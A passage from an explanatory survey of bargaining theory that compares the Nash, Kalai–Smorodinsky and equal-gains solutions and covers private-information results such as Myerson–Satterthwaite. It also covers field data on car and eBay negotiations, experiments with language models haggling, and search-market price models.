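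The argument for the lower price is that only the seller has lost something. Nakada and Nakamura (2025), in *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions*, quote the economist William Thomson, who asked, if the lost agreements all favoured one party, "why should the compromise be prevented from moving against him?" Nakamura (2025), in *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives and generalized Nash bargaining solutions*, similarly objects that Nash's axiom keeps the outcome fixed even when bargaining power has shifted.

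But the seller may not have lost any bargaining power. When both parties are patient, the offers in Rubinstein's model are all close to 7, which the buyer can afford, so the shortage of cash does not affect the outcome. The seller could not have obtained 10 by holding out for it, so it is hard to see why ruling out that price should cost the seller 0.60. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, a buyer who has 10 would also pay less if it could prove that it had left 2 at home.

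The choice is less obvious for an arbitrator, who may think what each party could have hoped for is relevant to a fair price. But Nakamura points out that the objection to Nash's axiom no longer holds if the arbitrator already has a fixed way of ranking outcomes. Someone who thinks 7 is the best price between 4 and 10 should also think it is the best price between 4 and 8.

### Monotonicity

Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced independence of irrelevant alternatives with an axiom called individual monotonicity. Under this axiom, if more agreements become possible but the buyer's best possible gain does not rise, the seller should not end up worse off. The same applies with the roles reversed.

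Nash's rule can violate it. Suppose the seller and buyer cannot pay each other and must choose one of three contracts or a lottery between them. One contract gives the seller a gain of 6 and the buyer nothing, another gives the buyer 6 and the seller nothing, and the last gives them 4 each. Both rules choose the contract that gives 4 each. The parties then discover a new contract that gives the seller 3 and the buyer 6. Its Nash product is 18, compared with 16 for the old agreement, so under Nash's rule they switch to it and the seller's gain falls from 4 to 3. Neither party's best possible gain has changed, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule still gives them 4 each.

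The seller could fairly complain that a new opportunity has made it worse off. But if the seller insists on the old contract and the buyer on the new one, the seller would accept up to a 25% risk of failed talks rather than concede, and the buyer up to 33%. Under Zeuthen's rule, the side willing to accept less risk gives way, which here is the seller. So monotonicity seems to deserve more weight in an arbitrator's award than in a forecast of what the parties will agree.

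Steinerberger (2026), in *A Metric on Solutions of the Bargaining Problem*, plots each party's gain as a fraction of its best possible gain and measures the distance between the solutions that two rules give. In this example, the Nash solution is at (0.5, 1) and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is at (0.67, 0.67), about 0.37 apart. Steinerberger proves that no bargaining problem puts them farther apart. In the example of the buyer with 8 in cash, the distance is about 0.18.

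The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the only one that satisfies monotonicity together with efficiency, symmetry and independence of the utility scale. We can follow Kıbrıs's short proof in the cash example. If we divide the seller's utilities by 4 and the buyer's by 6, each party's best possible gain is 1, and the price of 6.40 becomes the point (0.6, 0.6). A smaller problem contains only this point, the points (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), and lotteries between them. This problem is symmetric, so symmetry and efficiency make (0.6, 0.6) its only possible solution.

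The actual problem contains all of these agreements if a party can always give up part of its gain. It also has the same best possible gains. By monotonicity, each party must therefore receive at least 0.6 in the actual problem. Any other price would give one of them less, so the price must be 6.40.

### The units of utility

Unlike the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, the equal-gains (or egalitarian) rule depends on the units of utility.

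Take the cautious seller, whose utility is the square root of the money gained, and a buyer who does not mind risk. If the seller gains $g$ in money, the rules require the following:

$$\text{Nash: maximize } \sqrt{g}\,(6-g), \qquad \text{Kalai–Smorodinsky: } \sqrt{\frac{g}{6}} = \frac{6-g}{6}, \qquad \text{equal gains: } \sqrt{g} = 6-g.$$

The solutions are $g = 2$, about 2.29, and 4, so the prices are 6, about 6.29, and 8. Nash's rule and, to a lesser extent, Kalai and Smorodinsky's give a cautious seller less than the 7 that a bolder one would get. The equal-gains rule gives the cautious seller more than 7, because extra money adds less and less to the seller's utility, so the seller needs 4 in money to match the buyer's gain of 2.

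The price of 8 depends on the arbitrary choice of monetary unit, though. Suppose that prices are in dollars but we measure gains in cents. The seller's utility is then the square root of its gain in cents, and the buyer's is its gain in cents. These utilities are equal when the seller gains 576 cents and the buyer gains 24, since the square root of 576 is 24. The price is therefore 9.76 dollars instead of 8, while the other two prices do not change.

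Kıbrıs describes a 1969 result by Lloyd Shapley about rules that use even less information, only each party's ranking of riskless outcomes. For two parties, any such rule either gives one party everything or always chooses disagreement. Every seller prefers a higher price and every buyer a lower one, so rankings alone give no reason to choose 7 over 6 or 8.

Nash's rule thus depends on the shape of each bargainer's utility function but not on its units, as the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Thirteen Ways to Split a Cake* also points out. That shape comes from choices between lotteries, so it reflects attitudes to risk. The scale axiom will not satisfy someone who thinks such attitudes have no place in a fair division.

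### What comparing utilities makes possible

If we are willing to weigh one party's utility against the other's, we can require a stronger kind of monotonicity, in which neither party ever loses when more agreements become possible, whatever happens to the best possible gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule violates this requirement in the cash example. If the buyer's cash rises from 8 to 10, the price rises from 6.40 to 7, so having more money leaves the buyer worse off. Nash's rule violates it when the buyer's cash rises from 6 to 7. The equal-gains rule satisfies it.

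To stay monotonic, the rule wastes utility in some cases. Suppose that both parties care only about average money and the buyer has only 6. The seller can gain at most 2, so the buyer's gain must also be 2. A price of 6 would give the buyer a gain of 4, so the buyer must throw away 2. If the buyer kept them, its gain would fall from 4 to 3 when its cash rose to 7, and the rule would no longer be monotonic. The waste does not violate efficiency as Nash stated it, because no agreement gives both parties more, but most people would find it absurd.

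Kalai (1977), in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, studied a more general family of rules that keep the parties' utility gains in a fixed ratio. If the seller's gain must be twice the buyer's and both care only about average money, the price is 8. A weighted Nash rule that gives the seller a bargaining weight of two thirds sets the same price, but the two rules differ when the seller is cautious, because the Nash rule lets the ratio of gains vary with the shape of the feasible set.

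Proportional rules also give the same result whether the parties negotiate everything at once or in stages. Suppose the cautious seller first sells the buyer a basic version of the good, creating a surplus of 2. They then negotiate an upgrade that raises the surplus to 6, and the first deal stands if these talks fail. Under the equal-gains rule, each gains one unit of utility from the first deal and one more from the upgrade. The seller ends up with 4 in money, just as in a single negotiation. Under Nash's rule, the seller ends up with about 2.40 in two stages but only 2 in one, so the parties would have a reason to argue first about whether to negotiate in stages.

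An arbitrator can use these advantages only if there is a defensible way to compare the buyer's and seller's utilities. Money sometimes allows this comparison, for example between two large firms that both care about average profit. It is less helpful between a poor buyer and a rich seller, because the same sum may matter much more to one than to the other.

### When the rules agree

For many commodity prices, the choice among these rules makes no difference. If both parties care only about expected money and can pay each other any amount, the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and equal-gains rules all split the surplus over the disagreement payoffs in half, because the set of feasible gains is symmetric. The rules also agree when the parties bargain over the quantity and the total payment together, since money still transfers gains between them without loss.

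The solutions give different prices when something limits or distorts those payments, such as a shortage of cash, caution, or a contract that fixes only a unit price. In the earlier example, each unit costs the seller 4 and the buyer orders $(12-w)/2$ units at a price of $w$, so the seller can gain at most 8 and the buyer at most 16. The Nash price was 6. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule divides the gains in proportion to these maximums, so the seller gains half as much as the buyer and the price is 5.60. Equal gains require a price of about 6.67.

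| Situation | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Equal gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both care only about average money, with no limits | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Buyer has only 8 in cash | 7 | 6.40 | 7 |
| Buyer has only 6 in cash | 6 | 5.50 | 6, and the buyer wastes 2 |
| Seller's utility is the square root of its gain | 6 | 6.29 | 8, or 9.76 if we count in cents |
| Contract fixes only a unit price, buyer chooses quantity | 6 | 5.60 | 6.67 |

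### What utilities leave out

All of these rules share Nash's welfarism, so if the reservation prices are 4 and 10 and both parties care only about their average monetary gain, the price is 7 whether the good is a painting or a medicine. When need does affect the price, the person in need may pay more. A patient with no alternative treatment has more to lose if the talks fail, so under Nash's rule that patient pays more than one who has an alternative.

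Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984), in *On Dividing Justly*, tested whether people think a just division depends only on utilities. They asked 163 young people how to divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados between Jones and Smith, who want the fruit only for a vitamin. Jones's body gets 100 milligrams of it from each grapefruit and nothing from avocados, while Smith's gets 50 from each fruit of either kind. If both get nothing without an agreement, Nash's rule gives Jones all the grapefruit and Smith all the avocados. Only 2% of the respondents chose this division, while 82% gave Jones 8 grapefruit and Smith everything else, which would give each of them 800 milligrams.

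Another group of 122 people was given the same problem, presented as a matter of taste. Jones would pay up to $1 a pound for grapefruit and detested avocados, while Smith would pay up to $0.50 a pound for either. Only 28% chose the division that had been so popular before, and 35% gave Jones all the grapefruit. Because the utilities were the same in both versions, no rule that uses only utilities can match both sets of answers.

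The respondents did not consistently favour equal gains either. When Smith's body could extract only 20 milligrams from each fruit, 82% still equalized the vitamins, which meant giving Smith 8 of the grapefruit. When it could extract only 9.1 milligrams, just 38% did so, and most of the others gave Jones more. People seem willing to compensate somebody for a disadvantage, but only if the other person does not lose too much.

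Yaari and Bar-Hillel doubt that labelling utilities as "needs" or "tastes" in Nash's theory, and using a different rule for each, would work outside invented examples, because real utilities usually mix the two. A sculptor who requires expensive materials, for example, might be expressing a need or a taste.

Entitlement raises a similar problem. Nash's rule takes the disagreement point as given, however the parties reached it, and provides no basis for deciding which disagreement point is right. Yaari and Bar-Hillel quote the philosopher John Rawls's objection that bargaining theory lacks a starting point "acceptable from a moral point of view". In the fruit example, Jones gets 12 grapefruit under Nash's rule if both people start with nothing, but 9 if each is entitled to half of the fruit.

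The economist John Roemer argued more broadly in 1986 that a theory of justice has to consider which goods people are dividing. He had tried to express equality of resources as a set of axioms about dividing goods, and proved that they led back to equality of utility. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon agreed with his conclusion but objected to his argument because, as he wrote in *Equality of Resources and Equality of Welfare* (1986), the axioms already assumed that only utilities matter. One of them requires the same division whenever the effects on utility are the same, even if the goods are different, and someone who cares about resources has little reason to accept it.

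Scanlon would instead judge a division by how well it serves interests that people share, such as food, shelter and education. This lets us treat a medicine differently from a painting, but somebody has to defend the list. It also makes a unique answer less likely. *Justice for the symbolically inclined*, a Times Higher Education review of a book by Roemer, quotes his view that once a theory considers which goods are being divided, no solution will follow from "a small number of clear, appealing axioms".

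de Clippel (2009), in *Axiomatic Bargaining on Economic Environments with Lotteries*, offers a partial defence of Nash. He describes five negotiations that look identical in utilities, including a division of 4 dollars between two people who do not mind risk and a division of four apples and four bananas. He agrees that there is no obvious reason why they should have matching solutions. He then restates Nash's axioms in terms of goods, lotteries and preferences, and adds a condition that the outcome must not depend on how people rank options that are unavailable. Together these lead back to Nash's solution. A similar argument for the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution works only if the parties may bargain over several goods.

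De Clippel's extra condition is reasonable in a forecast, because it holds for the equilibrium of any procedure that can end only in available outcomes. The fruit experiment was about what is just, and a buyer and a seller who each want the best deal may not care about justice. The objection is therefore much more serious for a judge or regulator who wants to use the Nash price as a fair price.

### Would a rational arbitrator choose the Nash price?

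Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, raises a different difficulty for arbitrators. If one of two people must receive an indivisible object and no money can change hands, Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule both prescribe a coin toss. But according to expected utility theory, a coin toss is worth the average of its two results, so it cannot be better than both. An arbitrator who follows the theory could be indifferent between tossing the coin and giving the object to one of the two people, but could not strictly prefer the toss.

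The same problem arises when there is a price. If the buyer and seller care only about average money, a price of 7 and a coin toss between 4 and 10 are worth the same to them. An arbitrator who follows expected utility theory and prefers 7 to both 4 and 10 must also prefer 7 to the coin toss, and so cannot respect the parties' indifference.

Peitler's alternative is the relative utilitarian rule, which divides each party's utility by its best possible gain and maximizes the sum. It gives a price of 5.50 for the cautious seller and 8 for the buyer with 8 in cash. In the second case, the seller's best possible gain is smaller, so each unit of money the seller receives counts for more. In the original example, every price from 4 to 10 produces the same sum, so the rule leaves the price indeterminate, which is the problem Nash set out to solve.

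Peitler argues that much of a coin toss's appeal comes from something other than giving both parties a chance, the reason many people would give for calling it fair. People may enjoy being treated equally in public, for example, or may want to stop a biased arbitrator from favouring a friend. He asks whether a secret coin toss by an unbiased arbitrator would still seem better than a direct decision. He also cites the American Arbitration Association's statement that its arbitrators decide clearly for one party in over 94.5% of cases.

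The argument is much weaker against Nash's solution as a forecast. The buyer and the seller can each be perfectly rational and still reach an agreement that a single rational person would not choose on behalf of both.

### Weaker axioms

Some recent work weakens the disputed axioms instead of replacing them. Nakamura keeps the usual requirements of efficiency, equal treatment, continuity and independence of scale, but requires the outcome to stay the same after other possible agreements disappear only if the two parties' best possible gains are equal to each other both before and after. The price can therefore fall when the buyer has only 8 in cash, since the seller's best gain is then 4 and the buyer's is 6.

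The rules that satisfy these conditions all use weighted Nash products of the parties' gains, measured as fractions of their best possible gains. The weights can differ from one agreement to another. In a simple case, an arbitrator allows the seller's weight to vary within a range and scores each price with whichever weight gives the lowest product, which favours the party further from its best possible gain. Fixing the weight at one half gives Nash's solution and allowing the full range gives Kalai and Smorodinsky's, so the two are the extremes of one family. For the buyer with 8 in cash, the price is 7 with the weight fixed at one half and 6.70 with a range of 0.45 to 0.55. It falls to 6.40 with a range of 0.4 to 0.6, and widening the range further has no effect.

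*Axiomatic bargaining theory* (2025) derives another rule from five axioms described in its abstract as "classical and uncontroversial". One of them, midpoint domination, requires that each party get at least half of its best possible gain. The rule gives each party that half and then divides what remains equally. If the buyer has 8 in cash, the seller starts with a gain of 2 and the buyer with 3, and they split the remaining 1, so the price is 6.50.

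Nakada and Nakamura drop the requirement that a solution select a single agreement, arguing that an arbitrator who cares about several things, such as efficiency and equality, may be unable to rank every pair of agreements. Their rules instead select a set of agreements, which always includes the choice of some weighted Nash solution. For example, an arbitrator might reject a price only if another price has a larger weighted product for every weight on the seller between one third and two thirds. In the 4-and-10 example, this leaves all the prices from 6 to 8.

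## What changes when buyer and seller do not know each other's values?

Nash's rule and its rivals all assume that the buyer and seller know each other's reservation prices, but in most sales each party knows only its own. If both care only about their expected monetary gain and would gain nothing without a deal, the Nash price is halfway between the two reservation prices, which gives each party a reason to misstate its own.

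Suppose the seller and the buyer in the 4-and-10 example report their reservation prices to a mediator, who sets the price at the midpoint. If the buyer honestly reports 10, the seller can raise the price from 7 to 8 by reporting 6 instead of 4. Similarly, if the seller honestly reports 4, the buyer can lower the price from 7 to 6 by reporting 8. Each unit of exaggeration moves the price half a unit in the exaggerator's favor, as long as the sale goes ahead. But if the seller reports 8 and the buyer reports 6, the mediator will see no surplus to divide, and the two will miss out on a joint gain of 6.

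### Sealed offers

Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson worked out how far the parties would exaggerate in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983). In their game, the seller and the buyer each submit a price in a sealed envelope. They trade at the average of the two prices if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's, and otherwise they don't trade.

Let the seller's reservation price be $s$ and the buyer's be $b$. Each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the other is, and each party knows its own number and the range of the other's. In one equilibrium, the two parties submit

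$$\text{seller: } \tfrac{2}{3}s + \tfrac{1}{4}, \qquad \text{buyer: } \tfrac{2}{3}b + \tfrac{1}{12}.$$

To check the seller's rule, suppose that the buyer follows the other one. The buyer's offer is then equally likely to be anywhere between 1/12 and 3/4. A seller who asks for $x$ and considers asking for slightly more would get half of the increase whenever the buyer's offer is above $x$. If the buyer's offer is only just $x$, however, the seller would lose the sale and a gain of $x - s$. These effects balance when

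$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{3}{4} - x\right) = x - s, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x = \tfrac{2}{3}s + \tfrac{1}{4}.$$

The same reasoning gives the buyer's rule. The buyer's offer is at least as high as the seller's only if $b - s$ is at least 1/4, so the parties miss every trade with a smaller gain.

If they made every worthwhile trade, their expected joint gain would be

$$\int_0^1 d\,(1-d)\,\mathrm{d}d = \tfrac{1}{6},$$

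where $d$ is the difference between the reservation prices and $1 - d$ reflects how likely each difference is. If we start the integral at 1/4 instead of 0, the result is 9/64. The parties therefore keep about 84% of the possible gains. They miss 44% of the worthwhile trades, but these are the least valuable ones.

If the range runs from 0 to 12 instead, a seller who values the good at 4 asks for about 5.67, and a buyer who values it at 10 offers about 7.67. They trade at 6.67, a little below the Nash price of 7. A buyer who values it at 6 would offer only 5, so the same seller would not trade, and the pair would miss a joint gain of 2. *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000) observes that traders exaggerate most when a deal is most likely. A seller who values the good at 0 asks for 3, while one who values it at 9 asks for 9, because no buyer offers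 more.

The game has other equilibria. For instance, everyone might expect a price of 6, so that sellers who value the good below 6 ask for 6, buyers who value it above 6 offer 6, and the rest name prices that nobody will accept. The parties then get only 75% of the possible gains from trade. The price depends on what the parties expect of each other, as well as on their reservation prices.

The parties must also be willing to walk away. In 7 out of 32 meetings, the envelopes show a gain that is positive but too small for the rules to allow a sale. Both parties would then like to reopen the talks, but if they expected to do so, they would make different initial offers.

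### Why no procedure recovers every trade

One might hope that a cleverer procedure would do better. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that none can make every worthwhile trade happen. Their theorem assumes that

- the two reservation prices are independent of each other and private;
- each can take any value in some range, and the two ranges overlap;
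- both parties care only about average money;
- either can refuse to take part once it knows its own reservation price;
- no outsider subsidizes the trade.

The theorem covers haggling of any kind, because a mediator could reproduce the equilibrium of any bargaining game. The parties would tell the mediator their reservation prices, and the mediator would play their equilibrium strategies for them. If a party gained by lying to the mediator, it could also have gained by changing its strategy in the original game, which is impossible in equilibrium. So we need only consider procedures in which honesty is an equilibrium.

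Osborne and Rubinstein (1990), in *Bargaining and markets*, explain the logic with an example in which each party has two possible reservation prices. The seller's is 4 or 9, the buyer's is 5 or 10, and the four combinations are equally likely. The parties should trade unless the seller's price is 9 and the buyer's is 5.

A buyer who values the good at 5 will pay no more than 5, and a seller who values it at 9 will accept no less than 9. A seller at 4 could pose as a seller at 9 and get at least 9 from a buyer at 10, a gain of at least 5. It would meet such a buyer half the time, so lying would earn it at least 2.50 on average. If it is honest, it gains at most 1 from a buyer at 5. To do as well as by lying, it must therefore gain at least 4 from a buyer at 10, which requires a price of at least 8. But a buyer at 10 could pose as a buyer at 5, and by the same calculation it will be honest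 only if it pays a seller at 4 no more than 6. No price between these two can make both of them honest.

The parties can sometimes avoid this conflict when there are only a few possible reservation prices. If the seller's is 4 or 8 and the buyer's is 6 or 10, the price between a seller at 4 and a buyer at 10 can be anywhere from 6 to 8. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's example, the seller's is 1 or 4 and the buyer's is 0 or 3, and they can trade at 2 whenever both are willing. They cannot avoid the conflict if their ranges overlap and every value in those ranges has some chance of occurring, however small.

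An outsider with enough money could solve the problem. In the 4-and-10 example, the outsider would charge the buyer 4 and pay the seller 10. Each party's report would then affect whether the sale happens but not the amount that party pays or receives, so neither would have a reason to lie. But the outsider would lose 6, the whole surplus. It could not recover this with an entry fee, because a seller with the highest possible reservation price expects to gain nothing and would refuse to pay. When reservation prices are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Myerson and Satterthwaite show that the smallest sufficient subsidy is 1/6, equal to the expected surplus from trade.

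Myerson and Satterthwaite also show that no unsubsidized procedure does better in this case than Chatterjee and Samuelson's linear equilibrium. The sealed-offer game therefore loses 16% of the gains from trade because the parties have private information, and changing the rules without adding a subsidy would not reduce the loss.

The result depends on uncertainty about whether a deal is possible. If every seller's reservation price is below 6 and every buyer's is above 6, they can always trade at 6. Ausubel and colleagues add that uncertainty about the other party's patience, rather than its reservation price, need not cause any loss. The loss is also not inevitable if the two reservation prices tend to rise and fall together.

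A seller's private information can prevent more trades when it also concerns what the good is worth to the buyer. Suppose that a used car is worth between 0 and 10 to its owner, who knows its condition, with every value equally likely, and that it is worth 50% more to any buyer. At a price of 6, only owners who value their cars at 6 or less will sell. These cars are worth an average of 3 to their owners and 4.50 to the buyer, who would lose money on average by paying 6. The buyer would also lose money on average at any other price above zero, and no procedure can produce any trade, although both parties could benefit from a sale whatever the car's condition.

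Private information may also explain strikes and long legal disputes. In Rubinstein's model with known preferences, the parties agree at once. When they do not know each other's reservation prices, a seller may have to accept a costly delay to convince the buyer that its reservation price is high. The theorem also applies to these talks, but the inefficiency is delay instead of a failure to agree.

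### A Nash product for uncertain types

In 1972, Harsanyi and Selten extended the Nash product to allow for private information. Their version has a separate factor for each possible type of buyer and seller, weighted by that type's probability. They looked for the largest product among equilibrium outcomes, in which no type gains by imitating another.

Suppose that everyone knows the buyer's reservation price is 10, while the seller's is equally likely to be 4 or 8. If $L$ and $H$ are the expected gains of the low and high types of seller, and $B$ is the buyer's, the rule maximizes

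$$L^{1/2}\,H^{1/2}\,B.$$

With full information, the price would be 7 for a low-type seller and 9 for a high-type seller. But then the low type would pose as the high type and collect 9. Among the procedures that remove this incentive, the one with the largest Nash product has the low type always sell at 7 and the high type sell at 10 half the time. If the low type posed as the high type, it would have a 50% chance of gaining 6, for an expected gain of 3, the same as it gets by being honest.

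So a quarter of all meetings end without a deal, although a deal would always benefit both parties. They could avoid this by always trading at 9, but the buyer would then gain only 1 instead of 1.50, and the product would fall from about 2.60 to 2.24. The rule wastes no surplus in Nash's original problem, but it wastes some here because the only way to avoid waste is to pay every seller a price that suits the high type.

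When there are many buyers, the outcome also depends on whether the Nash product treats them as one party or as many. *Pareto-Efficient Multi-Buyer Mechanisms* (Babaioff, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies one seller and many buyers with private valuations. If the product multiplies the expected gains of all the traders, the buyers count for more because they outnumber the seller. For some distributions of valuations, the resulting procedure can lose nearly all of the possible surplus as the number of buyers grows. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, applied to the seller and the buyers as a group, always keeps at least half of that surplus. A Nash product with only two factors, the seller's revenue and the buyers' total gain, does about as well.

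### Trade that fails in practice

Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem limits what bargaining can achieve, but actual bargaining may fall well short of that limit. Larsen (2020), in *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, measured the shortfall in the wholesale auctions where American car dealers buy used cars. His data cover about 265,000 attempts to sell a car at six auction houses between January 2007 and March 2010.

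In these auctions, the seller sets a secret minimum price and dealers bid. If the highest bid is below the minimum, that bidder can negotiate. The auction house then contacts the seller, usually by phone, and the seller can accept the bid, end the talks or make a counteroffer. The two sides may keep alternating offers, as in Rubinstein's model. The records include offers from failed talks, which data on negotiated prices usually leave out.

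The records do not include reservation prices, so Larsen had to infer them. He estimated the distribution of buyers' reservation prices from the bidding, and that of sellers' from their responses to the highest bid. A seller who accepts 6,000 dollars must value the car at no more than that, and one who ends the talks instead must value it at no less. These responses put upper and lower limits on the distribution of sellers' reservation prices without a theory of how people haggle. Larsen then compared the actual trades with all the worthwhile ones, and with those the best possible procedure would achieve.

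| | Cars sold by dealers | Cars sold by banks, rental firms and other large sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of possible gains lost | 17–23% | 12–20% |
| Average loss per negotiation | $422–1,139 | $223–834 |
| Share of failed talks in which a deal was worthwhile | 49–64% | 58–69% |

Most of this loss is avoidable. For the cars that dealers sold, Larsen estimates that the best procedure consistent with the theorem would lose only 9 to 59 dollars per negotiation. The buyer valued the car more than the seller did in at least 82% of these negotiations, compared with half of the meetings in the sealed-offer example. The worthwhile trades that the best procedure would miss are mostly those with very small gains.

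Larsen suggests several reasons why the real talks do worse. The parties may have settled into one of the worse equilibria, or taking turns may itself be inefficient. The ideal procedure may also be too complicated to use, because its designer would need to know the spread of reservation prices on both sides. He notes that all these problems stem from private information and might disappear if the parties knew each other's reservation prices.

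The auction helps by selecting a keen buyer before negotiations begin. Larsen estimates that if the seller negotiated with a random bidder instead, the parties would lose 39–45% of the possible gains.

Consumers also miss many deals. Freyberger and Larsen (2024), in *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets?*, studied 12,012 negotiations over 36 products on eBay, where a buyer can respond to a listed price with an offer. For one popular mobile phone, a deal was worthwhile in at least 50.8% of cases, but buyers and sellers agreed in only 27.6%, so they missed at least 46% of the worthwhile deals. For the median product, they missed at least 37%.

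These failures are a serious problem for the Nash solution as a forecast, because it predicts that the parties will make every worthwhile deal. Applying it only to completed sales leaves out the pairs who could have gained from trading but did not.

Economists can compare the two sides' bargaining power without assuming that either side knows the other's reservation price. Larsen and Zhang (2021), in *Quantifying Bargaining Power Under Incomplete Information*, measure a party's power by dividing what it actually gains by what it would gain if it could make a single final offer. In the wholesale used-car trade, they find that buyers and sellers have similar power on average, but that sellers have much more when the seller is a manufacturer or when many buyers compete. This measure plays a similar role to a bargaining weight, but the two sides' shares need not add up to one, since some of the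 surplus may go to neither.

### Haggling between language models

Economists have to estimate reservation prices in field data, but experimenters can assign them. In 2026, several groups assigned them to large language models. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had five models haggle over ten cheap goods, such as a kilogram of rice or a packet of salt. Each model played both buyer and seller in 80 negotiations under each of four conditions, which differed in who knew the other side's reservation price. In each round, both sides sent a message and named a price at the same time. If the buyer's price reached the seller's within six rounds, they traded immediately at the midpoint of the two prices.

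When both sides knew both reservation prices, the average price was close to the Nash price, at most about 7% of the surplus below it. When only one side knew both, the less informed side gained most of the surplus with all five models, although standard theory predicted that the informed side would. Buyers who knew only the range of the seller's possible reservation prices gained 58–70% of the surplus on average, and sellers in the same position gained 62–68%.

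The uninformed side usually opened near the favourable end of the range it had been given. In about two thirds of negotiations, the other side could not have accepted that opening price without a loss. The uninformed side then made concessions but still finished ahead. The informed side misled its opponent about its own reservation price, yet it opened less aggressively than under full information and conceded more. Miceli-Barone and colleagues compare this to Schelling's observation that weakness can be a strength in bargaining, since ignorance had much the same effect as a commitment to a tough position.

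The reversal may depend on the set-up. Each model negotiated only with a copy of itself, a smaller model did not show the effect, and the theory concerns games with somewhat different rules. Buyer and seller could also always both gain from a deal. For rice, every seller's reservation price was below $2.10 and every buyer's was above it, so Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem does not apply. The models reached a deal at least 97.5% of the time.

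*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports 15,000 negotiations between five models in which neither side knew whether any price would suit both. The most successful model opened with extreme prices and conceded gradually, which earned it both the largest share of the surplus and the most deals. Exaggeration makes the parties lose trades in the sealed-offer game because they cannot revise their offers, but with several rounds a party can start with an extreme price and retreat from it.

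*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) studies a supply chain in which the buyer knows the demand for a product and the seller does not. Nine LLMs negotiated a quantity and a total payment 9,840 times. They agreed in 98.9% of cases, but took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical equilibrium. Delay reduced the surplus in this experiment, so the extra rounds wasted 21–34% of the possible surplus.

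In Liang and Xu's experiments, the uninformed side did not consistently gain more. When a model negotiated with itself, the uninformed seller received about 60% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 30% with Alibaba's. Differences in how patient each side was instructed to be accounted for 90% of the variation in the split that Liang and Xu could trace to their experimental design. This result fits Rubinstein's account of the bargaining weight better than it fits a general advantage from ignorance.

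## Does the bargained price approach the competitive price in a large market?

Edgeworth's contract curve does not determine the price at which two people trade, but he expected competition to determine it. We can test this by letting many buyers and sellers meet in pairs, applying Nash's rule to each pair, and comparing the resulting prices with the competitive price.

In most of the earlier examples, we knew what each party would receive if the talks failed. In a market, a seller who cannot agree with one buyer looks for another, so the seller's disagreement payoff depends on what the next buyer would pay, which also depends on disagreement payoffs. We therefore have to solve for the prices and the disagreement payoffs together.

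### A market that refills

Osborne and Rubinstein use a simple model. Each of $S$ sellers has one unit of a good and values it at 0. Each of $B$ buyers wants one unit and values it at 1, and there are more buyers than sellers. In every period, each seller meets one buyer at random, so a buyer has a chance of $S/B$ of meeting a seller. Each pair trades at the Nash price and leaves, and new traders replace them, so $S$ and $B$ stay constant. All traders have the same discount factor, $\delta$.

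Let $V_s$ and $V_b$ be the gains that a seller and a buyer expect at the start of a period. If a pair fails to agree, both try again in the next period, so their disagreement payoffs are $\delta V_s$ and $\delta V_b$. With equal weights, the Nash price $p$ gives both the same gain over these payoffs:

$$p - \delta V_s = 1 - p - \delta V_b.$$

A seller always meets somebody, so $V_s = p$. A buyer either meets a seller and gains $1-p$ or has to wait:

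$$V_b = \frac{S}{B}(1-p) + \left(1 - \frac{S}{B}\right)\delta V_b, \qquad\text{so}\qquad V_b = \frac{(S/B)(1-p)}{1 - \delta + \delta S/B}.$$

Putting both values into the first equation gives

$$(1-\delta)\,p = \frac{(1-\delta)(1-p)}{1 - \delta + \delta S/B}, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad p = \frac{1}{2 - \delta + \delta S/B}.$$

Suppose there are $B = 150$ buyers and $S = 100$ sellers. If $\delta = 0.9$, the price is about 0.59. As the loss from waiting shrinks to zero, $\delta$ approaches 1 and the price approaches $B/(B+S)$, which is 0.6. The competitive price for these traders is 1, because at any lower price 150 buyers want the good and only 100 sellers have it.

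The price stays well below 1 because a buyer who doesn't trade with one seller soon meets another. Sellers meet a buyer every period, while buyers meet a seller every 1.5 periods on average, so delay hurts a buyer 1.5 times as much. The surplus is divided in the same ratio, with 0.6 going to the seller and 0.4 to the buyer. In Rubinstein's alternating-offers model, the less patient party similarly receives less.

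### A market that empties

Now suppose that the same 250 traders all arrive at once and nobody replaces those who leave. All 100 sellers meet a buyer in the first period and trade. If one pair failed to agree, that seller would return the next day to find 51 buyers, including the one it had just met, and no other sellers. The seller would be sure of a new meeting, but each buyer would have only a 1 in 51 chance. The Nash price therefore satisfies

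$$p - \delta p = 1 - p - \frac{\delta(1-p)}{51}.$$

The price on the second day would satisfy the same equation, so we can use $p$ for both days. If $n = B - S + 1$ is the number of buyers who would remain, the solution is

$$p = \frac{1 - \delta/n}{2 - \delta - \delta/n}.$$

As $\delta$ approaches 1, this price approaches 1, the competitive price.

| Value today of a gain of 1 next period ($\delta$) | Price if new traders keep arriving | Price if nobody new arrives |
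|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.91 |
| 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Approaching 1 | 0.60 | 1 |

With only one extra buyer, 101 buyers to 100 sellers, the price still tends to 1 in the emptying market but to about 0.502 in the refilled market. A buyer who loses a deal in the emptying market may never get another chance, however patient they are.

However, a small entry fee would undo this result. Buyers who expected to pay almost 1 would not recover the fee, so some would stay away until buyers no longer outnumbered sellers. With 100 traders on each side, the formula gives a price of 0.50.

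### Whose supply and demand?

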